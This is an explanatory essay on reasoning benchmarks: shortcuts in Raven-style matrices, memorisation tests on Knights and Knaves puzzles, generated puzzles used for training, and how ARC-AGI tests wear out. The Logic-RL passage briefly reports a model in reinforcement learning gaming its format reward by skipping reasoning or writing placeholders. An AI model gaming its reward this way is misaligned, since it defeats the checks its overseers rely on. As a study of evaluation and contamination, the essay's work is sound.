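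For text, Chandak and colleagues let a model answer freely and ask a second model whether the response matches the reference answer. On hard mathematics questions, they measured how well multiple choice and matching each agreed with the true grades, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Multiple choice scored 0.26, and 85% of its errors favoured the model being tested. Matching scored 0.97, even when a very small model did the comparison.

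ARC also offers no answer options, since the solver must fill in a blank output grid. Beger and colleagues showed that a solver can still find an unintended rule in the demonstrations.

### Fair options, few rules

Repairing the answer options leaves the number of rules small. I-RAVEN's four rules and five attributes allow at most 20 pairings. Its seven layouts change how the puzzles look but use the same rules.

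PGM has five relations: OR, progression, AND (the third panel contains only what the first two share), XOR (it contains only what appears in exactly one of them) and consistent union (the three panels take their values from one common set, in any order). Each relation applies to an attribute of either the shapes or the lines in the panels. Excluding combinations that make no sense, such as a progression of line types, leaves 29. Each of the 1.2 million training puzzles uses one to four of these combinations.

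Raven designed each matrix by hand. Barrett and colleagues took PGM's relations partly from a 1990 catalogue of relations common in Raven-style tests. PGM samples from this fixed list and can't add new relations. The human test may not need many more, because people take it with little practice.

With enough training, networks can do very well on the repaired puzzles. CPCNet's developers reported that it scored 98.5% on I-RAVEN. When Małkiński and Mańdziuk trained every network with the same standard procedure, CPCNet scored only 70.4%, so these scores depend heavily on tuning. Another network, SCL, scored 83.4% under that procedure. It scored only 32.0% when the test puzzles applied rules to colour and shape that the training puzzles had applied only to other attributes, though this was still the best score of the 13 networks.

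PGM had included tests of this kind from the start. Its generator first samples the building blocks, then chooses values that obey them. It fills in the remaining attributes, either keeping them constant or varying them at random as a distraction, and finally draws the panels. Because the program records the building blocks behind every puzzle, Barrett and colleagues could decide exactly what to keep out of training. They made eight versions of the dataset, and trained a separate copy of WReN on each:

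| What is new in the test puzzles | WReN, familiar puzzles | WReN, test puzzles | Options only, test puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing except the particular puzzles | 63.0% | 62.6% | 22.4% |
| Colours and sizes between the trained ones | 79.0% | 64.4% | 18.4% |
| Colours and sizes above the trained range | 69.3% | 17.2% | 14.1% |
| Pairs of familiar building blocks | 63.9% | 41.9% | 15.0% |
| Pairs of familiar attributes | 46.7% | 27.2% | 12.7% |
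| Seven of the 29 building blocks | 63.4% | 19.0% | 11.6% |
| Any rule about the type of line | 59.5% | 14.4% | 14.4% |
| Any rule about the colour of shapes | 59.1% | 12.5% | 12.5% |

The test puzzles in different rows may differ in difficulty, so the safest comparisons are within a row. WReN could often combine two building blocks that had appeared only separately in its training. But when it had not been trained on any rule about the colour of shapes, it did no better with the whole matrix than the blind network did with only the options. It had learned rules about the colour of lines, and Barrett and colleagues think a person who could apply XOR to the colour of lines could almost certainly apply it to the colour of shapes.

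The row for colours and sizes above the trained range is harder to interpret. Those puzzles use the same rules as the ones with in-between values, on which WReN did fairly well. Barrett and colleagues suggest that the network may have failed to perceive values outside the trained range. If so, a drop on a held-out test can come from errors in perception as well as in reasoning.

Training WReN to name the rules helped only in some cases. Its score rose from 41.9% to 56.3% on new pairs of building blocks, but only from 19.0% to 20.1% on entirely new building blocks. Six years later, Mondal, Cohen and Webb (2024) wrote in *Slot Abstractors* that networks built for these puzzles still generally needed very large training sets and generalised poorly beyond them. Their design tries to improve generalisation by passing on the relations between objects but not what the objects look like.

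All of these were small networks trained on one type of puzzle, and their scores are now out of date. General-purpose models can attempt matrices without such training. *VRIQ* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Zhong and Psounis, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from 2026, on 141 abstract matrix puzzles. It got 85.1% right at medium reasoning effort and 80.1% at high effort. People got 88.3%, but they gave only 60 answers, so the gap between them and the model may be due to chance. Two other leading models did much worse, with Gemini 3.1 Pro scoring 60.3% and Claude Opus 5 scoring 46.1%.

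Two people solved every VRIQ puzzle before it went into the set. For the puzzles made from realistic images, reviewers also looked for options that a solver could identify without the rule. Reviewers can catch an option that obviously stands out, but anyone checking puzzles one at a time would probably miss a leak like PGM's, which was worth about ten percentage points across a large test set.

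## Memorising puzzles and learning to solve them

A language model can get a puzzle right by remembering it, even if nothing in the puzzle gives away the answer. In *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained two models on puzzles from their own generator to see how much the models memorised and whether they learned anything else. Both models are now out of date, but the researchers knew which of these puzzles the models had been trained on. Outsiders rarely know this about newer models.

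### Knights and Knaves

The study uses a type of puzzle that appeared in a 1978 book by the logician Raymond Smullyan. Everyone on an island is either a truthful knight or a lying knave. Each islander makes a statement, and the solver works out who is which. In one of the study's puzzles, Oliver says "Oliver is a knight and Jacob is a knave", and Jacob says "Oliver is a knight if and only if Jacob is a knight".

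Jacob claims that the two are the same kind. If Jacob is a knight, the claim is true, so Oliver is a knight too. If Jacob is a knave, the claim is false, so they are different kinds and Oliver is a knight. Either way Oliver is telling the truth, so Jacob is a knave.

All these puzzles have the same logical form. Let B₁ stand for "person 1 is a knight" and S₁ for what person 1 says, and so on up to person N. A knight's statement is true and a knave's is false, so B and S must match for each person:

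(B₁ ⇔ S₁) ∧ (B₂ ⇔ S₂) ∧ … ∧ (B_N ⇔ S_N)

Here ⇔ means "has the same truth value as" and ∧ means "and". A solution is any assignment of knights and knaves that makes the whole formula true.

The generator takes a seed, the number of people, and limits on how many parts a statement can have and how deeply those parts can nest. For each person it randomly picks either a simple claim that someone is lying or telling the truth, or a compound claim using "not", "and", "or", "if" or "if and only if". It skips statements like "I am lying", which neither a knight nor a knave could make.

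A solver program then tries every assignment (4 for two people, 256 for eight) and keeps the puzzle only if exactly one works. About 30% of random eight-person puzzles pass.

A third program, the perturber, makes a small change that gives the puzzle a new answer. For instance, if Oliver says "Jacob is a knight" instead of "Jacob is a knave", Oliver is still a knight but now Jacob is one too. The perturber can also replace one person's whole statement. It makes up to 2,000 attempts, stopping when the changed puzzle has a single solution that differs from the old one.

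Other changes affect only the wording. The program can use unusual names, shuffle the statements, or replace knights and knaves with pairs like angels and devils. It can also swap the words "knight" and "knave" throughout, so that knaves tell the truth and knights lie.

Xie and colleagues trained Llama3-8B, a small open model from Meta, and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, using a separate copy of each model for each puzzle size from two to eight people. They used 1,000 training puzzles per size, but only 200 for two people because there were too few different puzzles of that size. They trained some copies on the answers alone and others on worked solutions as well. The puzzles were hard for most models of the time. Without this training, no model tested except OpenAI's o1 solved more than 70% of the two-person puzzles or 11% of the eight-person ones.

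### A score for memorisation

A student who has memorised the answers to a practice exam will do well on the same questions and badly on slightly altered ones. The memorisation score measures this pattern. Suppose a model solves c out of n puzzles, and k of those c remain solved after a small change. Its accuracy is c/n and its consistency is k/c, and the score is

accuracy × (1 − consistency) = (c/n) × (1 − k/c) = (c − k)/n.

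For example, if a model solves 90 of 100 puzzles and still solves 54 of those 90 after they are altered, its consistency is 54/90 = 0.6 and its score is 0.9 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.36. The score is the share of all the puzzles, here 36 of 100, that the model solves only in their original form.

A low score can mean that the model is bad at the puzzles. A model that solves 3 out of 100 can't score above 0.03, however it solved them.

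A positive score doesn't prove memorisation either, because a model can also get one through careless mistakes. If a model has memorised nothing and solves any puzzle of this kind with probability p, it will solve the original and fail the changed version with probability p(1 − p). This is 0.09 for p = 0.9, well below the 0.36 in the example, and at most 0.25, when p = 0.5. So carelessness can't explain a score far above 0.25 unless the changed puzzles are harder than the originals.

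After training, GPT-4o-mini got nearly all of its training puzzles right. On eight-person training puzzles, memorisation scores reached about 0.5, twice the highest score that carelessness could produce. Scores were generally lower on puzzles the models had not seen.

They were also lower for most changes of wording than for changes of logic. But rewording usually leaves the answer the same, so a model that recognises the puzzle can still give the answer it remembers. The difference therefore doesn't show that the models were reasoning about the reworded puzzles.

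Swapping the roles was the exception, reducing accuracy to nearly zero and giving Llama3-8B a memorisation score of about 0.8. Random guessing would solve one in eight three-person puzzles, so the models were probably making a systematic mistake. Xie and colleagues suggest that the models associate knights with honesty and disregard the new definition. They call the swap "somewhat adversarial" and base their main conclusions on the other changes.

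Another possible explanation is that the models did not learn to use the sentence defining knights and knaves, because it never changed during training. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, found this problem in Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes onto targets. A small model trained on the commands "up", "down", "left" and "right" succeeded 98% of the time, but it never succeeded when the instructions renamed the commands A, B, C and D.

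The model could still play the game, but it was ignoring the instructions about command names. In a further test, the instructions specified numbers but the game accepted only the old words, and the model succeeded 93% of the time. When the researchers varied the command names during training, success with the letters rose to 92%. They did not try this on Knights and Knaves, but it would be easy to test by varying the role names in the training puzzles.

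### How a model can do both

Training also made the models better at puzzles they had not seen. Training on puzzles of one size generally improved accuracy on other sizes too. In the largest experiment, Xie and colleagues trained GPT-4o-mini on 10,000 eight-person puzzles, with answers but no worked solutions. Its accuracy rose from nearly zero to 52% on new eight-person puzzles and reached about 90% on puzzles with four or five people.

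There are about 10²⁴ different eight-person puzzles, so the model can't have been recalling the answers to the new ones. It can't have been guessing either, since a guess is right one time in 256.

These results are compatible with the high memorisation scores because a model can recall some answers and work out others. The score can even rise while the model gets better at reasoning. Suppose that early in training a model solves 30 of 100 training puzzles but fails 24 of those after a small change, giving a score of 0.24. Later it solves all 100 but fails 50 after the change, giving a score of 0.50. Its score has risen, but so has the number of puzzles it can still solve after the change, from 6 to 50. Llama3-8B showed this pattern. As training went on, its memorisation score rose, but when the puzzles it had solved were changed, it failed a smaller share of them.

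Xie and colleagues also studied the internal activity of Llama3-8B. For each puzzle size, they gave the model 200 correct and 200 incorrect conclusions and fitted a simple classifier to tell the two apart from that activity. The classifier was almost perfect in the middle layers, but they scored it on the same examples they had fitted it to, which makes the result less impressive. The comparison with the model before training is better evidence, because the classifier did much worse there.

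Xie and colleagues also trained Llama3-8B on answers that were all wrong, and it still improved. They made each wrong answer by flipping the identities of a random number of people in the puzzle, from one to all of them. They think the model may have learned from the identities that were still right. But in a five-person puzzle, an average of three identities would be wrong, which is worse than tossing a coin for each person. Some of the gain may have come from learning to answer in the expected format.

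GPT-4o-mini improved when no more than half of its training answers were wrong, but not when all of them were. These results are weak evidence that models learn to reason from practice, and the results on new puzzles are much stronger evidence.

None of this shows what method the models learned. Xie and colleagues raise the possibility that the models learned shortcuts that work for only some of the puzzles, which could explain why they never scored 100% on new puzzles.

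### What a new seed can prevent

O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues (2025), in *MATHEMAGIC*, argue that changing the seed makes a benchmark robust to memorisation. Their generator takes sums from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and changes the rules of arithmetic in one of nine ways. For instance, "+" might mean "multiply", or every result might be 5 too high. In the version that tests rule-finding, the model sees worked examples and has to infer the change. The seed determines the sums and details like the number added. (GSM-Symbolic similarly makes new versions of school maths problems.)

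O'Brien and colleagues ran an experiment that tests their claim quite well. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, on 2,500 sets of examples for each of the nine changes, all from one seed. Accuracy on the training examples rose for most of the nine changes, by up to 60.6 percentage points. On new examples, most of the gains were much smaller, and accuracy on sums with swapped digits fell by 21.4 points. So the model had mostly memorised its training examples.

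The exception was a rule that reverses the sign of every result, so that 123 + 10 gives −133. Accuracy on this rule rose by 46.8 points on the training examples and by 55.1 on new ones. A model trained this way will do better whatever seed the developers choose. When the researchers trained on only the other eight rules, accuracy on this one still rose by 31.3 points, so some of the improvement didn't come from practising it. Accuracy on the other rules they left out barely changed or fell.

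New seeds therefore protect against a model memorising individual puzzles, but not against it learning to solve that type of puzzle. GPT-4o-mini rose from near zero to 52% on Knights and Knaves puzzles it had never seen, so a new seed would not have removed the gain. In that study, training on 10,000 puzzles helped much more than training on 1,000. With more practice, a model might learn more of the nine arithmetic rules, though O'Brien and colleagues didn't test this.

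New seeds don't remove shortcuts in the generator either. With no examples and no description of the rule, most models scored just under 20% on MatheMagic, because ordinary arithmetic sometimes gives the right answer. Rotating the digits of 52 by two places, for example, gives 52 again. The scores varied little across the five seeds tested.

A small family can also run out of new puzzles. The family of number series with equal steps had only 25 members, so seven random draws from it have about a 60% chance of including a repeat. *REASONING GYM* argues that its generators eliminate concerns about memorisation because no two puzzles are identical. This is plausible for eight-person Knights and Knaves, where 10,000 random puzzles would almost certainly all be different, but not for a family as small as the number series.

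MatheMagic is also designed to make adding new rules easy. New rules can expose family learning, so adding them could do more to keep the benchmark useful than changing the seed.

### Generators as training material

A program that can make unlimited puzzles and check the answers is also useful for *reinforcement learning*. In this kind of training, a model attempts a problem, a program scores the attempt, and high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely.

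*Logic-RL* (Xie, Gao and colleagues, 2025), by a different team, used Knights and Knaves this way. The team trained a 7-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 series on fewer than 5,000 puzzles with three to seven people. A response earned 2 points for a fully correct answer and lost 1.5 for a wrong one, or 2 if the program couldn't find an answer. It also gained or lost a point for its format. The team tightened the format rules as the model found ways round them, such as skipping the reasoning or writing a placeholder in its place.

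The model's average response grew from about 500 to 2,000 tokens (pieces of words) over the first thousand training steps. Its accuracy rose enormously, even on eight-person puzzles, which were not in its training set:

| Model | 2 people | 5 people | 8 people | Average, 2 to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B before training | 49% | 11% | 1% | 19% |
| Qwen2.5-7B after training | 99% | 92% | 67% | 89% |
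| GPT-4o | 68% | 32% | 11% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91% | 78% | 83% | 81% |
| o3-mini (high effort) | 99% | 95% | 83% | 94% |

After training, the small model had a higher average than DeepSeek-R1, a far larger reasoning model from early 2025. The small model's 89% shows that practice on this generator works, and that what the model learned extends to somewhat larger puzzles. But comparing that score with the score of a model that had no such practice doesn't show which one reasons better in general.

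(Even scores for one untrained model can differ wildly. Xie, Gao and colleagues list o1 at 20% on eight-person puzzles, while the 2024 memorisation study gives 86%.)

REASONING GYM offers more than 100 generators for this kind of training. *TRON* (2026) adds 520 more for reasoning about images and cites several other collections of text puzzles for training.

It is hard to know which puzzles are new to a model. *Sharpness-Guided Group Relative Policy Optimization via Probability Shaping* (2025) uses Knights and Knaves puzzles for both training and testing. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses two-person versions to test whether a method developed for maths generalises to logic, and reports a gain of 26 points. Comparing a model's scores before and after can still show that a method helped, because both versions share the same earlier training. But the final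 score is hard to interpret unless we know whether the original model had already been trained on these puzzles.

### Is reinforcement learning better than imitation?

The usual alternative to reinforcement learning is *supervised fine-tuning*, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. Xie, Gao and colleagues compared the two on Knights and Knaves. For the fine-tuning, they had the original model attempt the training puzzles many times, then trained it on the shortest correct response to each one. They tracked its accuracy on new puzzles and its memorisation score on the training puzzles.

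Fine-tuning raised accuracy slightly, but the memorisation score rose quickly. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy much more, while the memorisation score barely rose or even fell. The researchers concluded that fine-tuning leads models to memorise, whereas they learn to generalise through reinforcement learning.

The comparison put fine-tuning at a disadvantage, though. The original model solved 40% of three-person puzzles but only 2% of seven-person ones, so most of the fine-tuning examples were probably easy. Some correct answers to the small puzzles would have been lucky guesses. Choosing the shortest responses also favoured brief reasoning, while the model trained with reinforcement learning could write longer and longer responses.

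Lin and colleagues got a different result by fine-tuning a small Qwen model on better Sokoban examples, which included worked reasoning and varied command names. The fine-tuned model succeeded 97% of the time when letters replaced the usual commands, compared with 76% for reinforcement learning. On larger boards with an extra box, the rates were 40% and 10%. Fine-tuning also did better in most of their tests on an arithmetic card game.

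But the worked reasoning came from another model that had already learned these games through reinforcement learning. The study therefore shows that varied examples matter a great deal and that fine-tuning can pass on methods learned through reinforcement learning, but not that fine-tuning alone would have produced equally good methods.

Reinforcement learning doesn't prevent memorisation either. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026) reports that models trained this way on question answering memorised false statements from their own practice attempts, especially on hard questions. Reinforcement learning can also bring out answers that a model memorised earlier. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found that restoring parts of three layers of a model to their state before reinforcement learning lowered its accuracy on MATH-500, a maths test the paper treats as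 contaminated, from 98% to 86%.

### Does practice transfer to new rules?

If practice on generated puzzles improves general reasoning, it should help with problems from other generators. Early results were promising but uneven. Xie, Gao and colleagues report that training on Knights and Knaves puzzles raised scores by 125% on AIME and 38% on AMC, two American maths competitions. These are relative gains, so a rise from 8% to 18% would be a 125% gain.

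*REASONING GYM* trained a 3-billion-parameter model on one category of puzzles at a time and tested it on others. Training on algorithm puzzles raised its algebra score from 24% to 53% and its geometry score from 1% to 23%. But training on algebra or games slightly lowered its score on ARC-style puzzles.

They also trained two small models on generated maths problems and tested them on MATH, a public set of competition problems. Qwen2.5-3B improved from 48.5% to 58.2%, while Llama-3.2-3B improved from 45.1% to 46.2%, a gain small enough to be chance. Qwen may have improved more because the training helped it recall answers it had already memorised, but the developers didn't check for this. Both models improved by just half a point on GSM8K.

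Later work found that practice does not always improve performance on other tasks and can even reduce it. *LegoEnv* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on 1,516 generated environments for AI agents. Scores on the training environments kept rising, but the pass rate on the evaluation tasks levelled off at between 38% and 41%, up from 37.6%, a gain that was not statistically significant. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026), a survey, cites a result in which training on maths and puzzles together lowered coding performance by about 23%.

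Ning, Liu and colleagues (2026) report the most careful test of that year in *Witness*. In their puzzles, a model draws a path across a grid and has to discover the hidden rules that make a path valid. They trained Qwen3.8-27B, a recent open model, with reinforcement learning on 22 games, then tested it on 17 private games with rules that were not in the training set.

They also tested for family learning on four of the training games, checking whether practice helped with new boards that followed the same rules. In one game, the average number of levels the model completed rose from 1.2 to 6.4 on boards it had practised. On new boards it rose almost as much, from 0.8 to 5.9. The model improved less on the other three games, but the improvements again carried over to new boards.

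The effect on new rules was much smaller. Across the 17 private games, the number of levels solved rose from 67 to 122 out of 1,700 (about 4% to 7%). On four outside tests of skills like breaking ciphers and choosing informative experiments, the model gained 4.1 points on average (95% confidence interval 2.1 to 6.2), so some of what it learned transferred beyond the generator. A smaller model with 9 billion parameters didn't improve even on the training games.

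Ning and colleagues then gave the 27-billion-parameter model a written description of the rules in eight other games. Before training, the description raised its score only from 8.0 to 10.1, on a scale where 100 roughly means solving every level as efficiently as people do. After ten rounds of training, the model scored 15.9 without the description and 47.7 with it, so training had improved its ability to use explained rules far more than its ability to find hidden ones.

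## How people build puzzle tests, and how training wears them out

Chollet gave every ARC puzzle its own rule so that this kind of practice would help little. This worked for several years. Chollet, quoted by Willison (2024), noted that scores rose from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to only 5% with GPT-4o in 2024. But in December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% when it used 172 times as much computing.

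OpenAI had trained o3 on the public ARC puzzles, which are meant for training, and o3's score came from solving hidden ones. But outsiders can't tell how much lower it would have scored if it had been new to the format.

### A different rule for every task

The 2019 puzzles are now called ARC-AGI-1. ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, with the same format but harder rules. In ARC-AGI-2, a solver may have to apply several rules in sequence or work out what a symbol in the grid stands for. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the tests, roughly compares their difficulty in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), its paper on the third test. People need about 30 seconds for an average ARC-AGI-1 task and about 300 seconds for an average ARC-AGI-2 task.

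People wrote every task in both sets. The tasks draw only on ideas that children pick up by about the age of four, such as what counts as one object, whether a shape is closed, and how to count. Chollet and colleagues designed the public training tasks to introduce all of these ideas, so the hidden tasks combine familiar ideas into new rules. Vakde writes in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, a blog post about training a small model from scratch, that the public evaluation tasks also each have a different rule but need only concepts found in the training tasks.

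This matters because new combinations of familiar parts are easier for a trained model than new parts, as Barrett and colleagues found with PGM.

The human trials became more thorough over time. Two people tried the private ARC-AGI-1 tasks and scored 97% and 98%, and at least one of them solved each task. For ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize recruited more than 400 members of the public. Between two and ten of them attempted each task, and ARC Prize kept only the tasks that at least two people solved.

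ARC-AGI-2 also has two hidden sets of 120 tasks each. ARC Prize uses the *semi-private* set to test commercial models, which requires sending the puzzles to the company's servers. The company could in principle keep them, so ARC Prize accepts some risk of a leak. The fully private set is for an annual contest, where entrants hand over their programs and the tasks never leave the contest's computers.

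### How to train for a test nobody can see

A private test set stops a model from memorising the test puzzles. It doesn't stop a developer from making millions of puzzles like them. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes a simple way to do this:

1. Ask a model to write new tasks in the style of the public ones.
2. Have it solve them.
3. Check the solutions with a reliable program.
4. Train the model on the reasoning it wrote while solving them.
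5. Repeat.

ARC tasks suit this method well because each answer is a single grid that is either right or wrong. After enough rounds, nearly any hidden puzzle will closely resemble a practice puzzle, so the model will have little left to work out during the test.

A toy calculation shows why secrecy helps so little here. Suppose there are 100,000 rules that a puzzle writer might plausibly think of, and the hidden puzzles and the practice puzzles both draw from them at random. After N practice puzzles, a developer will on average have covered this share of the hidden rules:

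1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^N

Suppose a generator can make 100,000 different puzzles, and both the practice puzzles and the hidden test puzzles are drawn from them at random. A model will have seen about 1% of the test puzzles after practising on 1,000, 63% after 100,000 and 95% after 300,000. This happens even if the developer has never seen the test, because both sets come from the same pool. A model that can generalise a little would need less practice, since it could solve a test puzzle after seeing a similar one.

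A large company could easily afford to make hundreds of thousands of puzzle families. Liu and colleagues used AI agents to make new families of logic puzzles for $1.18 each. At that price, 300,000 families would cost about $350,000. The real cost would probably be higher, because new rules get harder to find as the collection grows and many of the agents' puzzles were faulty.

Hand-written puzzles have no generator for a developer to reverse-engineer, but a language model can write similar ones even if nobody knows how the author came up with the originals.

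Contest entrants openly train their models on artificial puzzles. NVARC, the team that won in 2025, used them heavily to train a model with 4 billion parameters, which scored 24% on the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen won a year later with 91.25%. This preparation is fair because the contest rewards people for building the best ARC solver they can. It is a problem with general-purpose models, because companies rarely reveal what they trained them on.

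### Gemini 3 and the colour code

ARC Prize believes that dense practice has already inflated scores on ARC-AGI-1 and 2. Its published evidence is a line from the reasoning of Gemini 3 Deep Think, a Google model from late 2025. The model received a puzzle as rows of digits. The prompt didn't mention ARC or say that the digits stood for colours, yet the model wrote "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid".

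Those are the right colours. Even given that the digits stood for colours, and a list of the ten possible colours, a random guess would have matched both correctly only one time in 90. So Gemini 3 had evidently learned ARC's colour code.

That evidence is limited, because a model could pick up the code from ordinary web text. The public puzzles have been online since 2019, along with papers and programs that use the code. Knowing the code also doesn't make a model good at solving the puzzles. Chollet and colleagues conclude only that ARC data is well represented in the model. They think this helps models solve the puzzles, but they say they can't measure how much, or tell whether the companies included the data deliberately.

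Relabelling the digits would be a more informative test. If 3 stood for red and 6 for grey, every rule about shapes and positions would stay the same, so a large drop in score would suggest that the model relies on its familiarity with ARC. A steady score would be less informative, because a model could also handle new labels if its developer had shuffled the colours in the practice puzzles, much as Lin and colleagues varied the command names in Sokoban.

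### Building ARC-AGI-3

ARC Prize concluded that hidden puzzles must differ in kind from the public ones. Its third test, ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026 and consists of small video games.

The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and has at most seven actions: five keys, an undo button and clicking on a cell. Nobody tells the player what the actions do or how to win. Nothing moves between turns, so quick reflexes don't help. Each game has several levels. The first is an easy introduction, and later ones combine what the player has learned.

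ARC Prize set up its own studio to make its puzzle games. A developer writes a description of a game, and colleagues review it before any coding starts. The developer then builds a prototype and tries it out on the team. If it works, members of the public test it. The studio planned for each developer to finish one game before starting another, but found it faster for each to work on three or four at different stages. It also wrote its own game engine, because Unity, a popular commercial one, was too slow for the work.

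Thinking of new games was often the hardest part, more so than coding them. The studio's rules exclude most of the easy ideas. A game can't use letters, numbers, pictures of real things like keys, or conventions like green for "go", and it should not resemble an existing video game. It also needs several mechanics (ways the game responds to the player). The studio considers a game badly designed if it has one mechanic and just gets bigger, although most puzzle generators raise the difficulty this way.

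#### Testing whether two games are different

The studio had a practical test for novelty. Take two games and write a program that solves each. Then try to write one program that solves both. If the joint program is no more than half as long as the two separate programs put together, the games are probably too similar. Writing L for the length of a program, a pair fails when

L(both) ≤ ½ × (L(first) + L(second)).

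This is a sensible idea, because two games that share a rule can share the code for it. But the threshold is very lenient. Suppose each game takes 200 lines to solve. The pair fails only if 200 lines are enough to solve both, so the second game needs no code of its own. If the two solutions share 150 lines, the joint program has 150 + 50 + 50 = 250 lines, and the pair passes even though three-quarters of each solution is the same.

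Pairs of unequal length are even harder to reject. If one game's solution takes 100 lines and the other's takes 300, the limit is 200. But if 300 lines is the shortest possible solution to the longer game, any program that solves both needs at least 300, so the pair can't be rejected.

Real programs are rarely as short as possible. A clumsy solution that lists every move might be longer than a general one that works out the moves for both games, so the test may catch more pairs in practice than this suggests. The test still looks like a way to find near-duplicates, and games that pass it could have a lot in common.

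#### Random play and human testers

To prevent wins by luck, the studio had programs press buttons at random. Every level after the introductory one had to remain unsolved through a million random moves. The studio also mapped the situations a player can reach in a level and estimated the chance that random play would solve it. That chance could be no higher than 1 in 10,000, except in introductory levels. In the first level of the game ls20, it is 1 in 355.

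These checks rule out luck but not smarter search. In a trial contest in the summer of 2025, the winner trained a small network to predict which actions would change the picture, then used it to explore efficiently. This method scored 12.58% on three hidden games, though it wasn't designed to understand them as a person would.

Ten members of the public tested each game, and the studio accepted it only if at least two of them finished every level the first time they played. If people kept getting stuck, the developer watched recordings of their attempts and revised the game. In all, 486 people tried 414 candidate games, and the final test has 135 games.

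Two out of ten is a low bar. If one person in five can finish a particular game, the chance that at least two of ten testers will do so is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ − 10 × 0.2 × 0.8⁹ ≈ 62%.

So a game that 80% of people can't finish would pass more often than not. Many of the games did much better, with six or more testers finishing them.

#### Making the hidden games different

Only 25 of the 135 games are public. The other 110 are split equally between a semi-private and a fully private set. ARC-AGI-2, by contrast, had about ten public tasks for every private one. The public games are meant to show people the format. They are easier than the hidden ones, which use a much wider range of mechanics, with little overlap.

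ARC Prize never reports official scores on the public games. To show why, it released a program that scores 100% on all of them by instance memorisation, replaying recorded human moves without any reasoning.

Something similar can happen with a *harness*, the software around a model that controls what it sees, what it remembers and which tools it can use. ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses using three of the public games, then tested the harnesses on the rest. With one of them, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game it scored 0% with or without the harness. The researchers had evidently built some of the right strategy into the software, and it helped only on games that suited that strategy.

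Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, report an even higher score from July 2026. Their harness makes a model write the rules of a game as a program, check the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. At the time, the best verified score on the semi-private games was below 8%. The two scores come from different games and harnesses, so we can't tell how much each difference contributes to the gap.

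Because the hidden games differ from the public ones, a developer can't prepare for them just by producing variations on the public games, but a company could still invent thousands of other games in the same format and train on those. ARC Prize calls this *domain-specific overfitting*. To keep such overfitting out of the official results, it tests only general-purpose models, with a short standard prompt and no special tools. ARC Prize can choose the prompt and the harness, but it can't control what a company used for training.

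ARC Prize tells contest entrants that the games "can't be memorized" because some are hidden. This is true of individual games, but a model could still have practised on similar ones, a problem the organisation's own paper describes.

The best evidence so far suggests that a little such practice doesn't help much. The model that Ning and colleagues trained on 22 games improved only slightly on games with new rules. But 22 games are nowhere near a dense covering, and nobody has published the same experiment with 20,000 games.

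### How fast the scores rose

AI scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose sharply over about a year and a half. In May 2025, o3 scored 3.0%, while people averaged about 60%, according to the forum post *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*. At stronger settings, o3 mostly timed out or failed to respond. ARC Prize reported that the best verified commercial model by December 2025 was Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 37.6% at a cost of $2.20 per task. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%, according to an ARC Prize figure quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026) in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

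ARC-AGI-3 scores work differently. For each level, the score depends on how many actions the model took (a) and how many a fairly efficient human tester took (h):

level score = (h/a)²

A model that takes twice as many actions as the person gets 25% for that level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Slightly beating the person earns a small bonus. Later levels count for more, so a model that finishes only the first three levels of a five-level game can't get more than 40% for that game. A total of 25% could therefore mean that a model won every game with twice as many actions as the person, or that it won only a quarter of them but did so efficiently.

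The table gives official scores on the semi-private games. I is the usual practice to report two setups, so the columns are separate:

| Date | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | – |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
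| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |
| By December 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The June score comes from an ARC Prize post that appears in Backlist's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), and the last three rows come from Faisal. Mowshowitz had put Fable 5.2 slightly lower in November, at 79%.

Each version of ARC-AGI has worn out faster than the one before. ARC-AGI-1 lasted five years, ARC-AGI-2 about 20 months, and ARC-AGI-3 less than six months on the adapted setup.

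#### Why the same model gets two scores

The two setups differ in what a model can remember. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each move. The model could still see its earlier moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again every turn. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also began to delete the oldest part.

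OpenAI changed both settings, keeping the reasoning and replacing the deletions with *compaction*, which summarises a long conversation so that it can continue. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

The adapted setup uses the same two features. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize defends keeping the standard setup as well, arguing that it treats all companies' models alike and that a truly general system should be able to cope with it. ARC Prize now publishes scores from both. The adapted setup seems closer to the conditions for the human testers, who could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier.

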